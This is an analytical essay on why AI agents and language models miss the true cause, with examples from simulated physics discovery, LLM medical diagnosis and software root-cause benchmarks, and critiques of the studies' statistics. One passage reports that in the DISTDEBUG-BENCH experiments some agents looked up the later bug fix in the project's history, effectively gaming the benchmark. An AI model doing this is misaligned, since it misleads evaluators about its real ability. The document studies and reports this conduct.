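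A checker keeps an agent from choosing a wrong candidate or defending one after it has failed, but it doesn't produce candidates. A perfect checker would have rejected the laws from all ten DiscoverPhysics runs in the world with invisible particles, and the models would still have needed to think of a hidden source. The rejections might have pushed them to look further, but GPT-5.5's four failed fits in the world with three kinds of particles were a fairly clear rejection, and the model did not change its approach.

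Someone also has to confirm that the checker tests the right thing. After OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, compared the statement verified in Lean with the result OpenAI intended. The statement was correct, although its bound was slightly weaker than the one in OpenAI's paper. He also calculated that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The proof check showed that the theorem is true, but it could not show that the algorithm has no practical use. Similarly, GPT's ecology program passed every test despite misidentifying which population uses which resource.

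Much real research has no checker. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better work by people. A model that overrates its first attempt may not make a second, even if it could have produced good ideas later.

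An agent can partly check its own law by predicting the result of an experiment before running it. In UNSATZ, the fitter adjusts the coefficients to every run the agent has made, so a new run doesn't really test an old program unless the agent first writes the fitted coefficients into the program as constants. More generally, Ji and colleagues recommend testing a hypothesis where it could fail instead of where the agent fitted it. This would expose many bad laws, but only within the range of experiments the agent's budget allows, and the agent still has to guess where its law is most likely to fail.

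## How do language models miss a diagnosis?

A patient's disease, unlike the laws in UNSATZ, nearly always has a name and a textbook description, and a language model's training data probably includes several such descriptions. A model that misses a diagnosis could therefore usually describe the disease if given its name.

A doctor's hypothesis space is the differential diagnosis, a list of diseases that could explain the patient's condition. *Medical reasoning in LLMs* (Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar, 2025) summarises the standard account, in which clinicians form hypotheses and test them against clinical findings. With experience, they also recognise many diseases quickly by comparing the patient with a mental picture of a typical case.

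*Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-year-old lawyer with persistent pain in his upper abdomen, which he puts down to stress. He had a duodenal ulcer two years ago and an operation for prostate cancer five years ago, and he smokes and drinks heavily. From this history, a doctor might list another ulcer, a return of the cancer, and liver disease as possible causes. The doctor then feels a liver with an irregular surface and sees swollen ankles, shrunken testicles, and small spider-shaped blood vessels on the chest. Cancer that had spread to the liver could make its surface irregular, but cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) explains all four findings and fits his abnormal liver tests, so it moves to the top of the list. Doctors also keep some unlikely diseases on the list because missing them would be dangerous.

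A doctor might instead hear about the prostate cancer, decide that it has come back, and pay little attention to the rest. Clinicians call this early commitment "premature closure." The term applies whether the doctor never thought of cirrhosis or thought of it and dropped it too soon.

### A distracting finding

Researchers had usually inferred premature closure from wrong answers. Al Essa and colleagues tried to observe it by measuring how long people read. They gave 58 fourth-year medical students the lawyer's case and 11 others, each in three versions. One version left out a distracting finding that suggested a different disease, one put it at the beginning, and one put it at the end. Each student diagnosed four cases in each version and never saw the same case twice.

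| | No distractor | At the beginning | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (1 = correct, 0.5 = partly correct) | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Share of answers that named the distractor's disease | 13% | 33% | 30% |
| Reading time per word (seconds) | 0.490 | 0.436 | 0.463 |

Students read 11% faster with the distractor at the beginning than without it. They read the physical examination, which came after the history, 16% faster. Al Essa and colleagues conclude that students accepted the wrong disease early and put less effort into the findings that followed.

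The evidence that the distractor's position mattered is fairly weak. The scores for the early and late versions did not differ significantly, and Al Essa and colleagues don't report a direct comparison of the two reading times. A distractor at the end misled almost as many students, although it could not have made them careless about findings they had already read. The students were also instructed to work quickly and told that "the first impression is often correct". Since the average score was only 0.27 without any distractor, many students probably didn't know the diseases well enough to diagnose them. Al Essa and colleagues suspect that a lack of knowledge makes people vulnerable to distractors.

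Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, notes that a Bayesian program would also shift towards the distractor's disease, because the distractor is evidence for it. The program would give the same diagnosis wherever the distractor appeared, so we could distinguish early commitment from ordinary weighing of evidence only if the order of findings changed the diagnosis. Norman adds that there is little evidence that teaching people to recognise biases reduces diagnostic errors, and that reviewers have failed to agree on which biases a given case contains. This matters for language models because many claims about their biases come from reviewers who read a wrong answer and name the bias behind it.

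### Models that fail the list and beat the doctors

The evidence on models looks contradictory. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received each case in stages, and their failure rates on differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%. *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, from the researchers' own institution, Mass General Brigham, reports that every model failed more than 80% of the time on the differential but named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time.

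Other researchers found that models' lists of possible diagnoses include the true disease more often than doctors' lists do. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested AMIE, a Google model for diagnosis, on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. AMIE's ten suggestions included the true disease in 59.1% of cases, compared with 33.6% for unaided clinicians. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) found that OpenAI's o1-preview listed the true disease in 78.3% of 143 cases from the same journal.

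Part of the conflict comes from scoring. Rao and colleagues gave full credit only if an answer included every correct disease and no incorrect one, while Brodeur and colleagues gave it if the true disease appeared anywhere in a list of any length. Suppose a model judges whether each of eight possible diseases belongs on the list, and is right 80% of the time on each, independently of the others. It gets the whole list right in only 17% of cases (0.8^8), so it fails 83% of the time under Rao's rule. But it includes the true disease in 80% of cases, about as often as o1-preview did under Brodeur's rule.

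Rao and colleagues' results suggest that many of the failed differential lists were mostly right. In their regression, accuracy, which apparently included partial credit, was only about 21 percentage points lower on differential questions than on final diagnoses, while the failure rates differed by at least 70 points.

Rao and colleagues interpret the failures as a sign that models "collapse prematurely" onto single answers, but a list also fails if it has one disease too many. The final diagnosis was also right more than 90% of the time, which doesn't fit the idea that models settle on a wrong disease early and stay with it. The researchers left the models' optional reasoning settings off. No physicians took the test, so we don't know how often doctors would have produced a perfect list.

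Lenient scoring has its own problem because a longer list has more chances to include the true disease, as a critic who writes as allenlimd raised in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*. Across 101 of Brodeur and colleagues' cases, o1-preview ranked the true disease first in 66.3% and among its top ten in 81.2%.

The length of AMIE's lists doesn't explain its lead, though. When McDuff and colleagues counted only as many of AMIE's suggestions as the clinician had made, its score hardly changed (59.4%). AMIE also put the true disease first in 29.2% of cases, compared with 15.9% for clinicians. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) found that a conversational version of AMIE beat primary care physicians at every list length in 159 scenarios. Memory of published cases is not an obvious explanation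 either, because o1-preview listed the true disease in 73.5% of cases published after its training data ended, not significantly fewer than the 79.8% of earlier cases.

### More information narrows the gap

Brodeur and colleagues also compared a later model, o1, with two experienced physicians on real emergency patients. The model and the physicians worked from the same health records at three stages, and two other physicians graded their lists of possible diagnoses without knowing the source of each list. In the published version, which covers 76 patients, o1 listed the right disease or a very close one for 51 patients at triage, when the record contained little more than the complaint, the vital signs and a nurse's note. The two physicians did so for 42 and 38. By admission to hospital, o1 did so for 62 patients and the physicians for 60 and 53.

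The model's lead over the better physician shrank from nine patients to two. One explanation is that o1 is better than physicians at proposing diseases when few findings suggest them. A blood test or scan can suggest a diagnosis to a doctor as well as support it, so doctors need less help coming up with possible diagnoses once the results arrive.

A computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* noted that the model and the physicians gave second opinions and made no decisions about patients in real time. This makes the comparison harder to apply to clinical practice. A good differential also includes more than the eventual diagnosis. On 18 teaching cases, o1-preview listed a median of 92% of the diseases that a doctor must not miss, which was not significantly better than physicians did.

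The newer *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* (2026) compared physicians with models including ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on an exam in prenatal diagnosis. The models matched or beat the physicians at recalling facts, but on questions about patient cases, even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below the chief physician. The chief physician is one senior specialist working in their own field. The best models at the end of 2026 are also well ahead of the ones tested and may do better.

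### Never listed, or listed too low

If a model's ranked list of diagnoses leaves out the true disease, the model may never have generated it as a hypothesis. If the disease is on the list but not ranked first, the problem is in how the model chose among the candidates or in the evidence it had. Published scores for how often the true disease is ranked first and how often it appears anywhere on the list are enough to separate these two kinds of miss.

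*NSIDDx* (Singh, 2026) reports such scores for Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model that ran in compressed form on an ordinary computer and listed five diseases per case. The cases came from published reports of uncommon presentations. The table shows where the true disease appeared in the model's lists.

| Who made the list | First | Lower on the list | Not listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE, 302 journal cases | 29% | 30% | 41% |
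| Clinicians without help, same 302 cases | 16% | 18% | 66% |
| o1-preview, 143 journal cases | 52% | 26% | 22% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, 500 uncommon cases | 42% | 33% | 25% |

Only the first two rows use the same cases and graders. Still, models leave out the true disease and rank it too low often enough that both problems matter. When the true disease was not ranked first, it was missing from the list in 58% of cases for AMIE and about 45% for o1-preview.

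The share of missing diseases depends on how strictly graders match names. Singh counted complete misses in 24.4% of the 500 cases, and in 25.6% of another 250 whose diagnoses appear by exact name in medical databases. A program counted a listed disease as a hit if its name was close enough in meaning to the true one. By that measure, the model found the disease in 75.2% of the 500 cases, but only in 34.4% if the names had to share important words and 6.6% if they had to be identical. Requiring identical names is too strict, because many diseases have several names. Matching by meaning may be too generous, because different diseases can have similar names. If so, the true disease was missing in more than a quarter of the cases.

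A model may also have considered a disease but left it off its list, especially when the list had room for only five or ten entries. The better test is to name the disease without adding evidence, and McDuff and colleagues came close to this with clinicians. The clinicians first made a list without help, then revised it using either AMIE or a search engine and other standard resources. Those who used AMIE added the true disease in 73 of the 302 cases, about a third of the cases in which it had been missing. Those who used search added it in 37 cases.

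The clinicians had the same patient findings before and after they used AMIE, so many of the diseases they added were probably missing hypotheses that they could recognise once suggested. AMIE may also have taught them facts about a disease, or they may have added its suggestions without much thought. Their lists grew from a median of six diseases to eight. Even with AMIE, clinicians listed the true disease less often than AMIE alone (51.8% compared with 59.1%). Some may never have seen the right suggestion, because they asked AMIE only three or so questions per case, and others may have rejected it.

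Models also miss diagnoses in everyday care. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), which covers primary care in Africa, reports that reviewers judged the differential reasoning incomplete in 15% of a model's responses. For a five-year-old who had snored and had a runny nose for a month, the model focused on sinusitis and did not consider enlarged adenoids. The model also caught diagnoses that clinicians had missed. For a 25-year-old woman whose clinician had diagnosed only a cold-like inflammation of the nose, it identified anaemia from her blood count.

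### What happens after the first list

*Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and Guo, 2026) tested four models on 28 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common lung disease, and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare autoimmune disease that affects several organ systems. The models named three possible diseases after reading the patient's history, then gave one final diagnosis after receiving examination and test results. The table shows how many of the 28 cases each model got right at each stage.

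| Model | Rare disease, first list | Rare disease, final | COPD, first list | COPD, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 20 | 25 | 26 |
| Doubao 1.5 | 12 | 22 | 23 | 25 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 5 | 7 | 25 | 26 |
| Leftdoctor GPT 3.5 | 4 | 8 | 25 | 23 |

DeepSeek included the rare disease in its first list in 12 cases and gave it as the final diagnosis in 20, so it added the disease later in at least eight. The four models together did so at least 24 times, even though the prompt had told them to base the final diagnosis on their differential. The new results may have suggested the disease.

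At least 32 of the 55 wrong final diagnoses in the rare-disease cases followed a first list that lacked the correct disease. Kimi and Leftdoctor gave 41 of the wrong diagnoses, and only nine of their first lists included the correct disease. Leftdoctor also dropped a correct diagnosis at least twice, since it listed COPD in 25 cases but gave it as the final diagnosis in only 23. It may have dropped COPD more often, because any cases where it added the disease later would offset the drops in these totals.

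Wang and colleagues also classified the errors behind the 55 wrong diagnoses, counting 61 because some diagnoses had more than one. In nine of these errors, the model favoured a common disease even though it had recognised clues to the rare one, so they look more like errors of selection. The most common error, with 21 instances, was ignoring negative evidence, such as a test result that counted against the model's diagnosis. This resembles a failure to revise, but Wang and colleagues do not report whether the model favoured that diagnosis before the result arrived.

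Favouring a common disease can be reasonable. If one disease is 1,000 times as common as another, and the clues are 100 times as likely under the rarer one, the common disease is still 10 times as likely. Half the cases in this test had the rare disease, so a model that relied on real-world frequencies would have been at a disadvantage. All four models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and each attempted every case only once.

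### A benign tumour that a model took for cancer

Yang, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases*, tested 15 models on 1,089 published cases with images. The models received information over an average of about five rounds and had to update their diagnoses each time. GPT-5 did best, with 33.9% of its diagnoses completely correct. About 45% were partly correct, often because it had found the right kind of disease but not the exact one. With less reasoning, GPT-5 was completely correct in 27.3% of cases. But among the open Qwen3-VL models, the versions trained to reason were completely correct slightly less often than the ordinary ones.

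Yang and colleagues describe five types of error and give an example of each:

- Failure to combine information: a model diagnosed lung cancer from early scans and cell samples, although the lesion later shrank and a biopsy pointed to a form of pneumonia.
- Wrong link between findings and disease: a model recognised the main signs of tick-borne encephalitis but attributed them to another inflammation of the brain.
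- Misread image: a model took gas in the colon for gas in the gallbladder.
- Premature closure: a model kept diagnosing a cancer after later evidence supported a benign tumour.
- Invented image finding: a model described parasite cysts that were not in the scan, and diagnosed a parasitic infection of the brain.

They do not report how often each type occurred, so we can't tell from their results how common early commitment is. The categories also overlap, since the model in the first example stayed with an early suspicion of cancer too. Moëll and colleagues did count errors for DeepSeek-R1, which got seven of 100 multiple-choice questions wrong. They attributed one of the seven errors to anchoring, or relying too heavily on a first impression.

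In the example of premature closure, the patient had an onychomatricoma, a rare benign tumour of the nail. The model first suspected melanoma under the nail, which was sensible to consider because missing it could be fatal. It then received magnified images of the nail, an MRI scan and pathology images. According to Yang and colleagues, this evidence supported a benign diagnosis, but the model still favoured melanoma.

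The model may have failed to revise its diagnosis, but there are two other possible explanations. It may never have generated onychomatricoma as a hypothesis, in which case melanoma was the best explanation it had. Or it may have misread the new evidence. Yang and colleagues removed the written imaging and pathology findings from the case descriptions, so the model had to interpret the images itself. If it mistakenly interpreted the pathology images as showing cancer, it had no reason to change its diagnosis.

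Tests like those suggested for AthenaBench could help distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could ask a fresh copy of the model to describe only the later images, and ask the original model whether onychomatricoma fits the case. Giving the original model the written pathology findings would help show whether it had misread the images.

### Does the order of the evidence matter to a model?

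By Norman's argument, a misleading finding is evidence that a model commits early only if it does more harm at the beginning of a case than at the end. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026), a review, reports that Hager and colleagues tested language models on 2,400 real patient cases and found them sensitive to the order in which they received clinical information. But this sensitivity could also mean that a model gives too much weight to the last thing it reads, which is the opposite of early commitment.

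The cases that Al Essa and colleagues used with students would make a good test. A model could diagnose each version many times, in a new conversation each time and without being told to hurry. Asking for a full list of possible diagnoses after each part of the case would show whether the model never listed the true disease or listed it and later dropped it. The length of the model's reasoning about the later findings could replace reading time as a measure, although a model can write a great deal about a finding without changing its diagnosis.

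## Why do agents blame the wrong cause of a software failure?

A software failure can be caused by a few lines of code that nobody has ever suspected, whereas a patient's disease is usually one that doctors already know. Finding the cause, which engineers call root-cause analysis, is hard because a fault in one component can make another component crash. For example, one component may pass bad data to a second, which passes it to a third, which crashes. The crash leaves a stack trace, a list of the functions that were running at that moment, which may include only functions from the third component. The logs contain only what programmers chose to record, and may not mention the first component at all.

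Most tests of coding agents ask for a patch and count it as a success if the project's tests pass, but a patch can pass without a correct diagnosis. Suppose the slow web service shows an error page whenever a request takes longer than one second. If an engineer raises the limit to five seconds, the error pages will disappear and a test that looks for them will pass, but the backup will still overload the shared disk every day at noon. Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) also point out in *What Resolve Rate Hides* that a failed test does not show why the agent failed.

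An agent can reach a correct answer with a wrong explanation. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark of cloud failures in which 76.0% of agents correctly identified a faulty service, but only 61.5% followed a verified path from the fault to the symptom.

### Scoring the diagnosis instead of the patch

In *DISTDEBUG-BENCH*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) score the diagnosis directly. They collected 120 real bugs from 11 distributed systems (programs that run on many machines at once), such as Kafka and Kubernetes. An agent gets the bug report, any attached logs, and the code as it was before the fix, and must name the blocks of code that caused the failure, with their files and line numbers. Three annotators used the historical fixes to identify the correct blocks. They found 219, with a median length of four lines, and 55 of the bugs have more than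 one.

The main score is block coverage, the share of a bug's blocks labelled faulty that the diagnosis includes. If a bug has two faulty blocks and the agent names five blocks, one of them faulty, its coverage is 50% and its precision is 20%. Each agent tried to diagnose each bug three times. The table shows average results for six models in the same simple scaffold. A bug counts as unstable if its coverage varied by more than 20 points between attempts.

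| Model | Faulty files named (%) | Faulty blocks named (%) | Precision (%) | Unstable bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.1 | 72.6 | 46.0 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.5 | 71.8 | 49.0 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.2 | 70.0 | 37.3 | 23 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 79.2 | 62.0 | 49.2 | 33 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 76.7 | 59.5 | 45.5 | 19 |
| o4-mini | 64.2 | 42.1 | 37.3 | 33 |

The top two models are effectively tied, because the 95% intervals for their block coverage run from about 65% to 79%. Both also blamed too much code, and more than half of the blocks they named were not among the labelled ones.

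GPT-6 Astra missed 27% of the faulty blocks but 14% of the faulty files, so roughly half of the blocks it missed were in files it had named. It also mentioned 83.3% of the faulty functions in its written explanations. In some cases, it had probably looked at the right code but blamed something else, which would be an error of selection.

Running the model again helped a little. GPT-6 Astra's coverage rises from an average of 72.6% to 76.5% if we count only its best attempt at each bug. Where coverage rose, one run included the true cause and another missed it. But its best attempts still missed most of the blocks it missed on average.

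A diagnosis can score zero because it blames a different but defensible place. Jiang and colleagues read 20 of GPT-5.4's zero-scoring diagnoses without seeing the scores. Four had the mechanism right and differed only about where to intervene, nine had a wrong hypothesis, and seven were incomplete. In a larger sample from all the models, two AI reviewers agreed that 4.5% of the missed blocks should have counted as found, and one of them, GPT-6 Astra, would have counted 16.3%. The scores are therefore probably somewhat too low but not badly wrong.

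In a small follow-up on six bugs, Jiang and colleagues gave a repair agent a good diagnosis, a bad one, or none. The agent edited the faulty block in 9 of 18 attempts with the good diagnosis, 2 of 18 with none, and 0 of 18 with the bad one. The good diagnosis fairly clearly helped, but the difference between a bad diagnosis and none could easily be chance.

These bugs are public, so the models may have seen some of the fixes in training. In early runs, some agents also looked up the later fix in the project's history. After Jiang and colleagues removed that history, the share of GPT-5.4's attempts that contained the bug's hidden identifier fell from 28.3% to 1.1%, and they discarded and repeated those remaining attempts. When GPT-5.4 couldn't see the code, telling it which bug it was looking at didn't help it name the faulty functions. This is some evidence against simple recall, but it doesn't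 rule out all memory of the fixes.

### When the report does not name the faulty code

How much of the faulty code a model finds depends heavily on what the bug report mentions. Among bugs with no usable stack trace, GPT-6 Astra found 94.8% of the faulty blocks for the 16 bugs whose reports named a faulty function, but only 65.6% for the 42 bugs whose reports named no faulty function, class or file.

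This looks like the effect of a missing hypothesis. A report that names the faulty function supplies that hypothesis. Annotators had checked that someone could diagnose each bug in the 42 vague reports from the material supplied, so those reports did not simply lack information.

But the two groups contain different bugs. People may write vague reports about the failures they understand least, and those may be harder to diagnose even when the faulty function is named. One could separate the two effects by adding a short list of plausible functions, including the faulty one, to each vague report. If GPT-6 Astra's coverage then rose to about 95%, the model had mostly failed to generate the right function as a hypothesis. If coverage stayed near 66%, the model could not recognise the cause even when the function was listed.

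A stack trace that leads to the wrong component may be worse than no stack trace. GPT-5.2-Codex found 44.9% of the blocks when a vague report had no stack trace, and 14.3% when the first of the project's own functions in the trace was in a different component from the fault. Only seven bugs had this kind of misleading trace, but 12 of the 17 combinations of model and scaffold scored below 40% on them. Distracting findings had a similar effect on medical students.

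### ZooKeeper-2845: the right clue and the wrong directory

ZooKeeper keeps a small database identical across several servers, which elect a leader by majority vote. In bug 2845, the leader, server C, writes a change to its on-disk log. Servers A and B restart before they receive the change and form a new majority without C. C later restarts and replays the change from its log, so it has an entry that A and B lack.

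The labelled cause is in the function that shuts a server down. An earlier change had made servers keep their database in memory to shorten the interruption during elections, so the copy a server used to synchronise with the others could differ from the log on its disk. An extra check during synchronisation could hide the problem and might pass a test, but the shutdown function would still keep the old data.

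Much of the report is about quorums and leader elections. ZooKeeper's code has a "server" directory with a "quorum" subdirectory, and agents often went straight to the subdirectory. The shutdown function is in the parent directory, so keyword searches inside "quorum" could not find it.

Jiang and colleagues compare two attempts by GPT-5.3-Codex. Both began by searching for the retained database. One then read the code that loads and synchronises the database, and blamed synchronisation. The other also searched for "clear" and "shutdown", opened the shutdown function, and found the cause.

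Starting in the quorum directory was reasonable. The original label for this bug includes a second faulty block there, so the directory was only part of the answer. In the failed attempt, the agent seems to have lacked the idea that shutting down might leave something behind. One could test this by asking the agent, at the end of its run, whether a server clears its database when it shuts down. If the agent then traced the inconsistency to the shutdown function, the hypothesis had been missing.

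Another ZooKeeper bug, 3769, shows how easily a missing hypothesis can be confused with a lack of evidence. The decisive clue is an exception (an error message) in one server's log. Agents opened that log early in both successful and failed attempts. In the successful attempts they searched it for "Exception", while in the failed ones they searched for terms about elections or read particular lines, and never saw the message. Those agents lacked evidence, but their first guess about the cause may have determined which words they searched for, in which case a missing hypothesis led to the missing evidence.

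### Do agents rarely revise their first idea?

Jiang and colleagues call this pattern tunnel vision and conclude that agents rarely revise their first hypothesis. To measure it, they counted a run as a late recovery if the agent's final diagnosis included neither of the first two source files it had opened. Late recoveries made up 26 of the 124 runs they could analyse (21%) and 9 of the 80 successful runs (11%).

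These figures do not support the conclusion. The 80 successful runs are among the 124, so we can work out what happened in the other 44.

| | Ended outside the first two files | Ended in at least one of them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 9 | 71 | 80 |
| Failed runs | 17 | 27 | 44 |
| All runs | 26 | 98 | 124 |

Failed runs moved to other files 39% of the time, more than three times as often as successful ones. We would expect the opposite if agents made wrong diagnoses mainly because they failed to move on. The 71 successful runs that stayed in the same file mostly reflect a good first guess, which left the agent nothing to revise. This measure doesn't distinguish an agent that opens the right file first from one that never leaves the wrong file.

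"Late recovery" also overstates what happened in the 17 failed runs, which ended somewhere new but still wrong. In some of them, the agent may have opened the right file first and then abandoned it. An agent can also revise its hypothesis completely without leaving a file, for example by blaming a different function.

The published totals give only a rough lower limit on how often an agent recovers after starting in the wrong place. If every successful run that stayed where it started had started in a right file, then at most 53 runs started in the wrong place (the nine successful late recoveries and the 44 failures), and at least 17% of them (9 of 53) recovered. The true share could be much higher, because some of the 44 failed runs probably opened the right file and misread it. Most of the 124 runs also used OpenCode, a scaffold that Jiang and colleagues tested mainly with older models,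 so even an exact figure would be weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra.

A better measure would start with the runs whose first files do not contain the cause. Researchers would ask the agent for its current explanation every few steps and mark the first evidence that contradicts it. They would then use the two checks suggested for AthenaBench, consulting a fresh copy of the model and naming the right answer, to tell whether the agent had failed to revise its explanation or had never thought of the true one. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) provides part of this method by checking whether individual claims in an agent's reasoning are true and how they affect the patch.

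*SWEeper-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can find and fix bugs in interactive software, and its results suggest that too little evidence is a more common problem there than a wrong explanation. Another model judged how far each run got. Averaged over 14 agents, 75.4% of runs reached the feature with the bug, 50.0% identified the faulty behaviour, 43.8% identified the cause, and 41.0% passed the test for the fix. The largest drop was therefore between reaching the feature and identifying the faulty behaviour. For instance, one agent accepted and retracted answers on a question-and-answer site but never opened a question through its short link, where the bug appeared. Once agents had identified the faulty behaviour, they found its cause in about 88% of runs.

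### Sixteen kinds of error in 48,000 cloud failures

Two larger studies classify the errors in agents' reasoning about cloud systems, where many small services run on shared machines. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) ran 48,000 simulated failures with six open models with 3 billion to 104 billion parameters. Each failure came from a single fault, such as a process that stopped or a machine that ran out of memory. The model received a list of alerts and information on how the components were connected, then gave its three most likely explanations, each naming a component and a type of fault.

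The best model included the right cause among its three explanations in 36% of cases on the smaller of two systems and 9% on the larger one. Random guessing would do so in 6% and 0.4% of cases. Investigating step by step with tools seldom worked better than reading everything at once.

Most models became more accurate when Riddell and colleagues left out the alerts about calls between services. With those alerts included, the models had focused on which service called which and neglected other connections, such as two services running on the same machine. The shared disk that caused the noon slowdown is one such connection.

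Riddell and colleagues sorted the errors in the models' reasoning into 16 types.

| Group | Types of error |
|---|---|
| General reasoning | Fabricated evidence; insufficient evidence; events in the wrong order; unsupported causal claims; anchoring; logical fallacies; contradictions |
| Diagnosing systems | Misread measurements; blaming the component that reported the symptom; blaming one copy of a service without evidence against that copy; arbitrary choice of evidence |
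| Procedure | Failure to update a belief; treating imagined tool output as real; excessive speculation; repetition; arithmetic mistakes |

The University of Waterloo's *LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis* used GPT-5 to check 3,073 of its runs for reasoning errors. Fabricated and insufficient evidence were the most common types. Anchoring, meaning settling early on one hypothesis without exploring others, was less common overall, but occurred more often in Llama 3.2 and Command R+ than in the Qwen models.

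The clearest predictors of a wrong answer were anchoring, repetition, arbitrary choice of evidence, and failure to update a belief, though these were not the most common errors. Each was associated with a drop of at least 15 percentage points in the chance of a right answer, and a relative drop of at least 45%. For example, if models without one of these errors were right 40% of the time, models with it would be right at most 22% of the time.

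Runs marked for insufficient evidence, by contrast, had slightly better results. This is because the task required three explanations for each failure, even though each failure had only one cause. At least two explanations were therefore wrong, and the model often had little evidence for them. The judge could mark a run for a weak third guess even when its first guess was right. Requiring three explanations is probably also part of why insufficient evidence was so common.

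The link between anchoring and wrong answers is better evidence than the count of late recoveries, because it compares runs with and without anchoring. But GPT-5 could see the true cause while it labelled the runs. Riddell and colleagues told it not to mark an error merely because the model disagreed with the true cause, but a judge given that cause may still be more likely to label the reasoning behind a wrong answer as anchored. Medical reviewers have the same problem when they name the bias behind a misdiagnosis. It would be easy to hide the true cause from the judge and label the same runs again. Hard cases could also cause both anchoring and wrong answers.

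This study also does not show how often models fail to think of a cause. The prompt listed the possible types of fault, and the model could look up every component, so the true explanation was always one it could consider. An agent searching millions of lines of code does not have a list of possible faults to work from.

### Reading the data wrongly

In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) gave agents the raw data instead of prepared alerts. They ran five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on 335 failures from the OpenRCA benchmark. A perfect answer had to give the right component, time and reason. The share of perfect answers ranged from 3.9% for Claude to 12.5% for Gemini.

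An AI agent searched the 1,675 runs for 12 kinds of error, and people checked its classifications. In 71.2% of the runs, the agent being studied misinterpreted the data. In 63.9%, it failed to examine a relevant component or measurement, and in 39.9% it mistook a symptom for the cause. In 18.6%, it accepted a finding without checking it against another source.

Incomplete exploration was a failure to test hypotheses rather than a lack of them, because the prompt had listed the candidate components and kinds of measurement. Some agents examined only processor use and never looked at the network, although the network was on the list. Prompting Claude Sonnet 4 for explicit hypotheses made it look at more measurements, but it still misread them and was no more accurate.

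Both cloud studies therefore found that errors in handling evidence were more common than early commitment, although their categories do not match exactly. Under Kim and colleagues' definition, an agent that stops at the first anomaly has mistaken a symptom for the cause, but Riddell and colleagues might call the same behaviour anchoring. Kim and colleagues do not compare successful runs with failed ones, so their percentages show how common an error was but not how much it affected the outcome.

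All five models often made the two most common errors, so Kim and colleagues conclude that the scaffold the models shared is at fault. In that scaffold, one agent plans and another writes code, and they exchange only summaries. But Kim and colleagues tested only one scaffold, so they can't separate its effect from the effects of a difficult task or of weaknesses common to all the models. Ríos-García and colleagues concluded that scaffolds hardly matter, but they compared only two, which were similar.

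Lu and colleagues have better evidence on this point, because they varied both the model and the scaffold. They studied 5,000 diagnoses of cloud failures made with nine scaffolds, then looked for the same errors on other benchmarks. The mix of errors varied less between models in the same scaffold than between scaffolds. So the scaffold seems to affect which kinds of errors an agent makes, though this does not show that it determines how often the agent makes them.

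The errors that lead agents to blame the wrong cause can be grouped into omitted evidence, misread evidence and unsupported reasoning. In one run, the agent reached the service that had caused the failure but did not look at its measurements. It then went back to the service with the symptoms and blamed that one. Scoring the run by which services the agent visited would have made it look like a near success, even though the agent never tested the right explanation.

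### Can a model's internal states reveal that it has settled?

Early mistakes are hard to find in the record of a run. *TrajAudit* (2026) describes a tool that looks for the decisive error in a failed coding run. The tool located 54% to 57% of the errors in the middle of a run but only 19% to 26% of those in the first fifth. When an agent goes wrong at the start, everything that follows is consistent with the mistake, so the record has no visible point where the agent's work changes from right to wrong.

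Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of commitment inside the model. They ran Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 questions, which it answered by searching for documents. At each step, they recorded the model's hidden state, a list of 8,192 numbers that represents what it has processed so far. They then measured how similar the hidden states were across the ten runs. They took similar states by the fourth step as a sign that the model had settled on a way of handling the question.

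Greater similarity at the fourth step was associated with less variation in run length (a correlation of −0.35), and two other models showed the same pattern. Given one stable question and one variable question, a monitor that compared just three unfinished runs of each would tell which was which about 81% of the time.

But the signal shows only that the runs have settled on an answer, not whether it is right. Average similarity was 0.903 for questions the model usually got right and 0.932 for questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. The correlation also came entirely from the easy questions. On the hard ones, where a warning would be most useful, it was −0.02.

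Much of the signal comes from what the runs read, since runs that find the same documents will have similar hidden states and behave similarly. The similarity of these texts predicted the runs' behaviour better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63, and once Mehta and Datta controlled for it, the hidden states added nothing significant. They also told the model to commit to a strategy after the third step. This made its runs 28% less variable than an irrelevant instruction of the same length did, but no more or less accurate.

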